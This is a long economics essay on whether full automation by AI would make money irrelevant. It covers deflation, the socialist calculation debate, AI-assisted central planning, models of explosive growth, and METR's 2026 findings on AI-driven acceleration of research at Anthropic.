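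The first stage also needs funding. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income and Deflation* reports that Musk has suggested "just issuing money to people". This works up to a point if output grows fast enough. Suppose the money supply equals 70 per cent of a year's output, people want to keep that ratio, and output grows by 30 per cent a year. The government could then issue new money worth about a fifth of a year's output without raising prices, provided banks created none. Anything more would have to come from taxes or public ownership of the machines. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that the people who gain most from AI may refuse to pay such taxes, Rogelberg reports.

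Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, has suggested a "Universal Basic Compute", which would give people a share of what AI produces (Semafor's *Musk pitches ‘universal high income’*). Giving people computing time instead of dollars would still limit each person to their share.

Musk's own statements have not moved on to the second stage. After an AI summit at the White House at the end of September 2026, he again forecast universal high income, two months after saying that money won't matter in 2036. *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also said jobs would evolve rather than disappear, which doesn't sound like full automation.

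### Why falling prices don't abolish money

In November 2025 Musk told Kamath that deflation would probably come in about three years. He has also presented deflation as a step towards money becoming irrelevant, but falling prices don't imply that it will.

Economists relate money to prices by the equation MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year the average dollar changes hands, P is the price level and Y is real output. If Y rises tenfold while M and V stay the same, P falls by nine tenths. A loaf that cost $4 now costs 40 cents, and $1,000 of savings buys what $10,000 did before. Someone who borrowed $100,000 now owes the price of ten times as many loaves. So money matters more than before to both the saver and the borrower. People tend to abandon a currency when the opposite happens and prices rise so fast that it soon buys nothing.

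Musk's ratio of money to output leaves out V, the rate at which money is spent. If people expect prices to fall, they may hold on to their money and spend it later, which would lower V and push prices down further. That further fall would happen only because people wanted to hold more money.

Very low prices can also make some goods free. When a price falls below the cost of collecting it, a seller may stop charging. Cafés give away tap water and sachets of sugar for this reason. If machines made most everyday goods that cheap, shops might give them away or include them in a flat fee. This is a good argument for the version of the forecast in which most goods are free, but it doesn't apply to goods that stay expensive because people compete for them. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make Money Obsolete* similarly predicts that an AI boom will cut many prices dramatically, but that people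 will still use money for whatever remains scarce.

### Not knowing what one will need

The Daily Economy considers uncertainty perhaps the most decisive argument against the end of money. People keep money in reserve because they don't know what they will need, and money can buy almost anything at short notice.

Ludwig von Mises made the point by imagining an economy with no uncertainty. There, he writes in a passage reproduced by the Mises Institute, "nobody needs to hold cash", because everyone knows what they will spend and when, and can lend out their money until then. Murray Rothbard, in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, agreed that money would be useless in such an economy, or nearly so. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, called the desire to hold money a barometer of how much we distrust our own calculations about the future.

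Guaranteed access to goods would remove much of the need to save for an uncertain future. People have less reason to save for illness where hospitals treat everyone for free. Similarly, if machines could deliver almost anything to anyone within a day, not knowing what you will want next year would be no reason to save. The argument from uncertainty therefore depends on scarcity, and adds little to the case for money where goods are reliably free.

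People would still have a reason to save for goods that nobody can guarantee to everyone. A couple might want to move near a grandchild who hasn't been born yet, in a town they can't predict, and no government can reserve a house for them in every town. The guarantee of other goods could also fail. Khosla makes abundance conditional on politics permitting it, so people have a reason to keep something of their own in case a future government or the owners of the robots break the promise.

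People in Mises's imaginary economy hold no cash, but they still have incomes and pay for what they buy. Perfect foresight, like perfect records, would remove the need for cash but would not remove the limit on what each person can buy.

### Households and communes

Families are the best evidence that people can share scarce things without paying. Andolfatto points out that friends and relatives constantly trade favours without money, as people in small communities have done throughout history. The economist Wallace (2014) gives the example of Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who may often be unable to barter but hardly need money, because each can see what the other does. In Wallace's view, money becomes necessary only when people can't monitor one another well.

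Households also have to limit what each member uses, but they don't do it with prices. A family with one car has to decide who takes it. Its members share one budget constraint instead of having one each, and they decide who gets what through affection, argument and parental authority.

Israel's kibbutzim extended this to communities of several hundred people, who for decades ate together and shared their income equally. They still used money with outsiders. Most have since introduced pay that depends on a member's job. Equal sharing gives people little reason to work hard, and the most skilled members could earn more by leaving.

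Sharing gets harder as groups grow, because people know less about each other and care less about each other's disapproval. Dentler observes that money replaces personal ties in large, mobile societies, as when parents pay for childcare that relatives once provided. Sharing can also be hard in small groups when members are anonymous. Bigoni's anonymous groups had only eight members, about the size of a large family, but without tokens or records they helped each other less than half the time by the end.

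Full automation would remove one of the main obstacles to sharing in larger groups, because there would be no work to avoid and no higher wage for skilled members to leave for. People could still take too much, and more easily than on a kibbutz if anyone could ask a machine for a castle. Villagers can shame a neighbour who does that, but a country of strangers would need a record of what each person had taken and a rule about how much is too much.

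## Allocating goods without prices

Strangers already share some scarce goods without prices. Doctors' surgeries see patients in order of arrival, oversubscribed schools draw lots for places, and wartime governments gave each household a ration.

### Queues, lots and quotas

A queue makes people give up time instead of money. Suppose concert tickets would just sell out at $40, but the organisers give them away, and everyone who wants a ticket values an hour at $10. The queue will grow until the wait is four hours, because with a shorter wait more people would join than there are tickets. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) points out that nobody receives the hours people give up, whereas the organisers could have spent the $40. The tickets also go to people with time to spare, who may not be the ones who want them most. Under full automation most people would have time to spare, so the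 queues would be longer. If people could send a robot to wait for them, the tickets would go to whoever could spare a robot for longest.

Drawing lots wastes no time and gives everyone the same chance. But someone who barely cares about living by the sea is as likely to win a seaside house as someone who has wanted one for years. Equal quotas have a similar fault, since they give everyone a week at the beach, including people who dislike beaches.

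Letting people swap what they get would fix much of this, but it would also bring back prices. In his 1920 essay *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Ludwig von Mises expected people in a socialist state to trade their rations, so that a music lover would give up cinema tickets to hear more concerts. Once many people do this, cinema tickets have a going rate in concert tickets, which is a price. If everyone starts accepting one kind of ticket in exchange for everything else, that ticket is money. To prevent this, an authority would have to ban swaps that both sides want to make.

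### The calculation debate

Queues, lotteries and quotas distribute goods that already exist. Somebody also has to decide what to make, and Mises argued that a socialist state could not do this rationally. People could trade consumer goods, but the state would own all the land, machines and raw materials. Nobody would buy or sell those, so they would have no prices.

A planner without such prices might know exactly how much steel and electricity each of two bridge designs would take. But if one design needs more steel and the other more electricity, the planner can't tell which is cheaper, because tonnes and kilowatt-hours can't be added together. Prices put both in the same unit. *The Mises Reader*, published by the Mises Institute, adds that a producer who can't make a profit at market prices learns that other people have a better use for the same materials.

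The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for steel, and the managers of state factories decide how much they want at that price. The board raises the price if they ask for more steel than there is, and lowers it if steel piles up. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange later called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age and thought a computer could solve the equations for the prices in under half a second.

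The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that a planner can also calculate such prices directly. Suppose a planner makes x units of one good, each worth 3, and y units of another, each worth 2, and wants to maximize their total value, 3x + 2y. Each unit of either good takes one unit of energy, and 100 are available, so x + y can be at most 100. Each unit of the first good also takes an hour of robot time, and 60 hours are available, so x can be at most 60.

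The best plan is to make 60 of x, which uses all the robot time, and use the remaining energy to make 40 of y, for a total of 260. One more unit of energy would allow one more y and add 2 to the total. One more hour of robot time would allow one more x but leave enough energy for one fewer y, so it would add 1. These gains are the shadow prices of energy and robot time. A shadow price is the amount one more unit of a limited resource would add to the planner's objective, and it exists even if nobody charges it.

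Shadow prices let people judge a new idea without seeing the whole plan. Suppose an engineer designs a third good that is worth 4 and takes two units of energy and one hour of robot time. At the shadow prices, these inputs are worth 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is more than the good itself, so it isn't worth making. Mises thought a planner could not make this comparison.

Strict abundance means that every shadow price is zero. Suppose, in the same example, that energy rises to 200 units and nobody wants more than 80 of y. The planner now makes 60 of x and 80 of y, with 60 units of energy left over. Another unit of energy would add nothing, so its shadow price is zero. But the shadow price of robot time has risen from 1 to 3, because an extra hour now allows another x without taking energy from anything else. It would fall to zero only if people also stopped wanting more of x, say at 50 units.

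In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Hayek asked where the planner would get the numbers. The example supplies the 3, the 2, the 100 and the 60, but in a real economy nobody has all the numbers. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) breaks Hayek's argument into five conditions. The relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. It also changes quickly, so a report may be out of date when it reaches the planner. Prices let people respond to changes they know nothing about. For example, a factory will use less copper when copper becomes more expensive, whether the cause is a strike or a flooded mine. Finally, prices do this only where there are property rights and competition.

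Kantorovich's method answers Mises only if the planner already has the necessary data, and Hayek denied that a planner could have it. But Hayek's objection depends on how people hold knowledge and how fast they can pass it on, and technology can change both. Martinelli (*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, 2024) thinks AI has reopened the debate because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

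### Where AI helps the planner

Lack of computing power is now a weak objection to planning. Ova, who doubts that anything can replace prices, estimates that a machine doing a billion billion operations a second could solve a plan with ten billion variables in about six days. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, handled about twelve million items a year. By the same formula, the machine could solve a plan for that many items in a fraction of a second.

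This estimate assumes that the planner can adjust every quantity smoothly. But some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to build a factory, and they make the best plan much harder to find. A planner could settle for a good plan instead, and Ova concedes that markets don't find the best one either. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which argues for planning in physical quantities such as kilos of rice, treats computation as settled. It proposes using machine learning to forecast demand wherever people's habits change slowly.

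AI may also weaken Hayek's point about local knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, it is better for the manager to own the café, because headquarters couldn't use the ovens well without that knowledge and ownership gives the manager a stronger reason to acquire it. If AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, this advantage of local ownership disappears, and the benefits of running the cafés together may outweigh the loss of the manager's motivation.

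With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is one fifth, coordination must make the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet this condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then limit how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. If it can handle only half of them, the required λ doubles. AI raises that limit, which makes central ownership better in more cases.

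Retail chains moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Hayek's examples of local knowledge included half-empty vehicles and spare stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a distant headquarters can now track these better than a shopkeeper could.

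However, all these companies operate inside a market economy. Walmart plans what goes on its shelves, but it buys at market prices and loses customers to other shops if it plans badly. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb is wary of drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms. He also thinks AI could instead decentralize decisions. Much of a chain's know-how in marketing and supply is at headquarters, and a café owner who could get the same skills from an AI might leave the chain.

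Cosmos Institute argues that some knowledge will never reach a planner. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but couldn't list the cues in his voice and posture that she is responding to. It is risky to assume that AI can't acquire such knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of unspoken knowledge, used driving as an example, and AI can now drive cars. An AI that had talked to millions of borrowers and seen which of them repaid would have more experience than any bank manager.

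### Honest reports and new wants

People can also mislead a planner about things they know well. In the worked example, anyone who prefers x has a reason to say each unit is worth 30 to them, because they give up nothing by saying so. If everyone exaggerates, the planner learns very little. Buyers in a market have less reason to exaggerate, since they have to give up something else to get what they ask for. Ova considers this a much stronger objection than the one about computation, because faster computers wouldn't make people report their preferences more honestly.

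Judging people by results can also go wrong, because they may meet the target without producing anything useful. In a well-known Soviet tale, a factory with a target in tonnes met it by making one giant nail. Ova also cites a theorem about a single buyer and a single seller who can each lie about what a good is worth to them. If neither has to take part and nobody subsidises them, no set of rules can guarantee that they make every deal that would benefit both. The theorem applies to both markets and planners, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

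Full automation could solve the production part of the problem. Soviet managers hid how much their factories could make because they wanted easy targets. In a robot factory, nobody would earn a bonus by hiding capacity, and the planner would know the true capacity as long as the AI systems running the factory reported it honestly.

Finding out what people want would still be difficult. An AI could try to infer it from their behaviour, but Ova argues that it would be learning from records of what people chose when they couldn't have everything, and that nobody would produce such records once prices were abolished. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and says that a way of revealing people's preferences without a budget constraint would defeat his argument. The planner could give everyone points to spend, but the points would be a budget constraint too. Or each person might have an AI assistant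 that knew them well enough to estimate how much they would give up for a house by the sea, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate to their assistants how much they wanted things.

A planner also has to anticipate wants that people don't have yet. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People wanted one only after they had seen it, so better data about their existing wants would not have helped.

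The story is less of a problem for planners than it looks, because Morita was in charge and overruled everyone else, which a planner could also do. Full automation would also make experiments easy: a planner could make a thousand samples of every odd idea and see which ones people kept using. But a market offers a choice of backers. An inventor turned away by one company can try another, but would have no alternative if a single planner controlled all the machines. The planner could give each person a share of robot time for experiments, though that would again limit what each person may claim.

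### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent. It calculates how much each sector must produce, including inputs for other sectors, and gives priority to essential goods. The ordinary market runs for ten rounds, in which firms produce more when they expect a higher margin and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. The other market works in the same way but has larger reserves and steadier prices.

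A separate part of the program then scores the results. It combines eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and environmental damage, into one measure of loss, and repeats the calculation with 25 sets of weights.

| Result (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Market with larger reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, first ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
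| Average loss, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner did better in every economy. Fernández Salguero also reports searching for conditions under which it would lose to the market with larger reserves, and finding none. The planner won again in each of another hundred economies.

He himself explains why these victories mean little. The program assigns 140 firms at random to 150 sectors, so in a typical economy about 40 per cent of sectors have no firm, and no firm can ever enter them. The planner supplies every sector. It also has a complete table of the inputs each sector needs, the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no planner could have. The market firms don't have to buy inputs. The score counts violations of people's rights, but the program sets the planner's violations to zero whatever the planner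 does.

The simulation doesn't test the harder objections to planning either. People who exaggerated their needs came out worse, but only because the program checked their reports against an audit signal that was already close to the truth. The list of goods never changes, so nobody has to discover a new want. Despite the paper's title, Fernández Salguero says the program doesn't test polycentric planning, in which many partly independent bodies, such as regional councils, make their own decisions and negotiate with each other. The program has only one planner, which receives some local information.

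His most solid result is that calculating the output needed from 2,600 connected sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. This supports the view that arithmetic is no longer the obstacle to planning.

### Who decides

A planner with perfect information would still need an objective. If the planner in the worked example counted x as worth 1 instead of 3, the best plan would be to make 100 of y and no x. No computer can work out which number is right, because choosing it means deciding whose wants count and for how much. In a market, the wants of rich people count for more. A planner could weigh everyone's wants equally or favour its friends.

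People would have little protection against a planner of the second kind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. Markets may not prevent this. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu observes that huge companies whose business is to centralise information control AI development.

Prices will probably survive unless one system plans the whole economy. Companies, governments and AI systems that own different machines and have different aims will want to trade, and the rates at which they trade are prices, even if no human sees them. A single planning system could do without these prices, but it would still have shadow prices.

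Some people who reason this way expect capital, meaning factories and data centres as well as the money to buy them, to matter more after full automation. Today a rich investor has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and some of the best won't work for money. But an investor could run as many copies of an AI worker as they could pay for. Money would buy results more reliably than it does now, and most people would lose the bargaining power that comes from their work. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep their citizens educated and content, because they need them as workers and soldiers. If machines did those jobs, that reason would be gone, and people who started with nothing would have few ways to become rich or powerful.

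One objection is that people who say money won't matter often mean only that saving for the future is pointless, because a tiny fortune or a modest public income will buy a very comfortable life. Someone who owned a whole planet would hardly live better than someone who owned half of one. This argument is convincing about comfort, but less so about wants that keep growing with wealth, such as political influence, large charitable projects, or extra years of life if those turn out to be expensive.

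Other critics reply that different kinds of capital, such as cash, land and a share in a power station, could fare very differently, and that a future government might not respect ownership of any of them. That is a good reason to doubt that today's rich will stay rich, but whoever controlled the machines would still be powerful. Critics also point out that elites that once seemed permanent have lost power because of new technology. In many of those cases, though, the newcomers rose through work or skills that had become valuable, and full automation would prevent people from rising that way.

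Vinod Khosla's condition that politics has to permit the abundance concerns the same danger. He posted it with a link to his 2024 essay, in which, Lichtenberg reports, he warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. Khosla thinks AI replaces human brainpower, while the microprocessor and the internet only extended it. He favours a universal basic income but doesn't predict that governments will introduce one.

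Khosla is right that producing abundance and sharing it are separate problems. But governments could share abundance with everyone without making money irrelevant. A basic income, or dividends from robot shares given to every citizen, would give many people their own claims on output, and they would go on trading. Either policy would be easier to win before full automation, while employers and governments still need people's work.

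## Where the figure of thirty per cent growth comes from

The figure of 30 per cent a year began as a definition in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times as fast as usual. World output had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, so he defined explosive growth as anything above 30 per cent. He explained that the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at the usual rate, and would double every two to three years at 30 per cent. Ten years of such growth would multiply output by nearly 14.

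Davidson was checking an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who thought "transformative AI" was about 80 per cent likely by 2100. She defined it as AI that pushes world growth to roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. If economists had good reason to expect growth of 3 per cent until 2100, her estimate had to be wrong. Davidson found no such reason in his full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

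In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. He thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. He also gave at least a 25 per cent chance to growth slowing so much that the economy would double only every 50 years or so by 2100. In the best survey he could find, experts on average expected output per person to grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all of them thought there was at least a 90 per cent chance that growth would stay below 5 per cent. But the survey had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century, and it had not mentioned AI.

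Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept the 30 per cent threshold but required world output to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by that much, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and warned against confidence in that number.

The figure became a prediction when Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the approach of superintelligence, that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond", and quite possibly several doublings a year. He said that this follows "fairly straightforwardly" from economists' models, and linked to works including Davidson's study. Davidson had thought the world might have one chance in ten of passing 30 per cent by 2100, while Aschenbrenner was writing about the 2030s. Aschenbrenner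 did write "could", and he expected regulation and public resistance to slow things down. Lists of industry forecasts now put his 30 per cent next to Dario Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent as if both were estimates of the same kind.

Nothing in economics makes 30 per cent the natural growth rate for an automated economy. Economists' models can give lower or far higher rates, depending on what the economists assume will speed up growth.

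### Extending past accelerations

The simplest argument is that growth has sped up before. The economist Robin Hanson assembled estimates of world output covering two million years and modelled them as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes. Aschenbrenner reproduces the doubling times: 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, 860 under farming, 58 in the age of early science and commerce, and 15 under industry. In the version with three modes (hunting, farming and industry), output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about two months, so output would grow 64-fold in a year.

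Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, said only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. His caution is justified, because three modes provide only two jumps from which to generalise.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, instead fitted one smooth curve to estimates that start in 10,000 BCE. Davidson reports that in these data growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so extending the pattern gives 30 per cent growth within decades.

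Roodman's curve is a power law, so its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before output becomes infinite. For his data, that happens in 2047. Growth is 0.3 per cent a year with 650 years to go, 3 per cent with 65 years to go, and 30 per cent with six and a half years to go, around 2040.

By the same arithmetic, growth should be about 9 per cent a year in 2026, but it is about 3 per cent. The curve has been well ahead of the world economy for some time, so we can already doubt it before 2047.

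The old data are also poor, because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE and estimates for that period depend heavily on guesses about population. Ben Garfinkel criticised extrapolation from such figures in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020). A commenter on the paper defended part of the extrapolation argument. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power B. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, but growth accelerates for any B above zero. The commenter argued that Garfinkel's case counts against B = 1 and that readers could mistake it for a case against acceleration in general. The commenter also complained that almost nobody in the dispute, including Garfinkel and Hanson, had systematically explained how to measure how well a curve fits noisy data.

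Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, discusses how much this matters in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks that if history turned out to contain distinct modes of growth and very little steady acceleration, his conclusions about AI would still look about right, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. He notes that most growth models imply explosive growth under full automation anyway.

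That seems the right way to treat the historical record. It gives us a reason not to rule out a change in the growth rate, but it is a bad guide to when a change would happen or how large it would be. Davidson calls this attitude the "ignorance story". To get beyond it, he looks at why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

In his explanation, better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. Output per person in those countries has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. If Davidson is right, growth won't accelerate again unless something else takes the place of the extra people.

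### Machines that build machines

Machines could take that place if they could build more machines without workers. Suppose robots do all the work, and let A be the value of what one robot produces in a year divided by the price of a robot. If a robot costs $50,000 and produces goods worth $75,000 a year, A is 1.5. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on new robots. Each robot pays for s × A new ones a year, so the number of robots and total output both grow at the rate s × A. With a saving rate of 20 per cent, growth is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, or 30 per cent a year.

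Robots also wear out. If a tenth of them break down each year, growth falls to 20 per cent, and A has to be 2 to bring it back to 30.

This growth is fast but steady. It needs no new inventions, and it doesn't accelerate unless robots become cheaper or more productive, or people save more.

Saving can't do this today because, as Davidson notes, a fixed number of workers can use only so many machines before another adds very little. Robots would remove that limit.

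Hanson estimated the change in growth in a 2001 paper that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. In his model, machines are expensive at first and take only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. As they get cheaper, they take most of the others. Growth is 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence spreads and about 40 per cent a year afterwards, close to the rate at which he assumed computing capacity was improving.

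Erdil and Besiroglu asked how cheap an AI worker has to be. Their economy divides its savings between AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and ordinary capital. Doubling both doubles output, and technology stands still. Growth in this model is proportional to s divided by c to the power of 0.7, where 0.7 is the weight of labour in production. With figures for the size of the American workforce and capital stock, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

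c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

The estimate of c starts from the human brain, which by one best guess does the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so each AI worker would need $15,000 of hardware, provided the software uses it as efficiently as the brain does. At that cost the condition holds with a saving rate of 20 per cent, about what Western countries have saved in the past and well below the rates of Japan, China and Singapore.

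The result is sensitive to c, the cost of an AI worker. If c is $30,000, the economy has to save about 32 per cent of its output. If the guess about the brain's computing power is too low by a factor of ten, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it makes. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, so an AI worker that lays bricks would cost more because it needs a body. The calculation also assumes that AI workers wear out at a rate far below 30 per cent a year, but a company that replaces its chips every five years loses 20 per cent of them a year.

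On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu held the price of hardware constant, though it has usually fallen. They also found that growth is only slightly lower if investment takes several years to turn into working machines. Their calculation is best read as showing only that 30 per cent growth does not require absurd numbers, because the inputs are too rough to show more.

### Increasing returns

If AI also does the research, technology is no longer fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument is that growth would then accelerate. This argument depends on two numbers.

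One of them, β, measures the returns to capital. If β is 1, doubling all the machines doubles output. The argument for this value is that a second copy of every factory, staffed by machines, should produce as much as the first. If β is lower, perhaps because the second set of factories has to use worse land, output less than doubles.

The other number measures the returns to research. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement in technology takes more effort than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent, since 2 to the power of 0.32 is about 1.25.

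Growth accelerates if the two numbers add up to more than 1:

0.32 + β > 1

If β is 1, doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Output available for investment has then grown by more than the inputs did, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.68, output doubles and growth stays steady. Below 0.68, growth slows. β would fall that low only if copying factories worked quite badly, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu find increasing returns hard to avoid.

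People do the research today, and more output no longer leads to more people. An economy can't double the number of researchers through investment, so the condition fails for now, however high the returns to research are.

Meeting the condition does not determine when growth will be fast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of the excess over 1, which is 0.32 if β is 1. Output then has to grow about ninefold for the growth rate to double. An economy that started at 3 per cent growth would need most of a century to reach 30 per cent. One that started at 30 per cent, because its robots were already cheap enough to allow it, would reach infinite output in little more than ten years. Near-term growth therefore depends mainly on the cost of the machines, and increasing returns determine whether fast growth lasts.

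No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, and Davidson lists this among the objections to models that predict it. The usual reply is that the equations describe growth only until some limit stops it. This is fair, but the limit might as easily come before growth reaches 30 per cent as after.

Erdil and Besiroglu call the evidence for the argument moderately strong. The theory behind it fits some broad facts about the history of growth, such as that growth accelerated while food limited the population and stopped accelerating once population growth slowed. Other economists explain growth mainly by institutions such as secure property rights, and in their view adding more workers and researchers, human or not, would not be enough to produce thirty per cent growth.

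### Two feedback loops

Erdil and Besiroglu treated the economy as one sector that AI had largely taken over. By 2026 AI was doing a lot of work in software research and much less elsewhere, and economists had begun to model this difference.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector helps the others. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, for example, and better software helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

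Because the effects of the two loops add up, neither has to be strong enough alone. Software research could run into diminishing returns and still set off explosive growth if it also improves chips and earns money to buy more of them.

In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists say that checking the condition requires knowing labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and chips, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI can do. If AI took over the same share of tasks everywhere, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent would double steady growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in computer hardware than in other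 fields.

They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and output goes to infinity (a singularity) within six years.

These numbers depend on the assumption, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, that more of one task can always make up for less of another. Suppose AI does a fifth of the work in making something and people do the rest. If AI's contribution rises a millionfold while people's stays the same, output rises by a factor of about 16 (a million to the power of one fifth), and it would keep rising if AI's contribution did. The assumption rules out weak links, which are tasks that production cannot do without and that limit output however cheap the others become. With weak links, output would level off while people were still doing four fifths of the work.

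Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI, but say that the six-year run leaves them out. In an economy with bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, because the tasks that humans still do limit total output, and growth gradually slows. They call this "endogenous dampening".

They answer that AI might keep taking over new tasks. If it does so fast enough, the human part of the work shrinks quickly enough to cancel the dampening, and growth can still explode. This result is useful because it identifies what to measure, namely how fast automation spreads. But that speed is an open question, and it takes the place of a doubtful assumption about how tasks combine. The 13 per cent threshold also no longer applies, because once there are bottlenecks, automation has to keep advancing and not just reach a certain level. They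 add that even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to explode.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The technological loop has begun to show up in data from one company. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

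The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and adding models from all other developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

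In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single step up in 2026 and no other change of pace. He thinks that explanation no longer fits when the newest internal models, which the public has not used, are included.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with a rough guess of 80 per cent, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also lists reasons why the doubling may overstate the gain. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

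Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

Evidence from Anthropic bears directly on the growth models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it. Yet the company's progress only doubled. METR treats the users' reports as very weak evidence, since they came from informal polls and one person's gain is not the company's. But if they are even half right, most of the time people saved on their own tasks did not lead to faster progress, which is what one would expect if research has its own bottlenecks.

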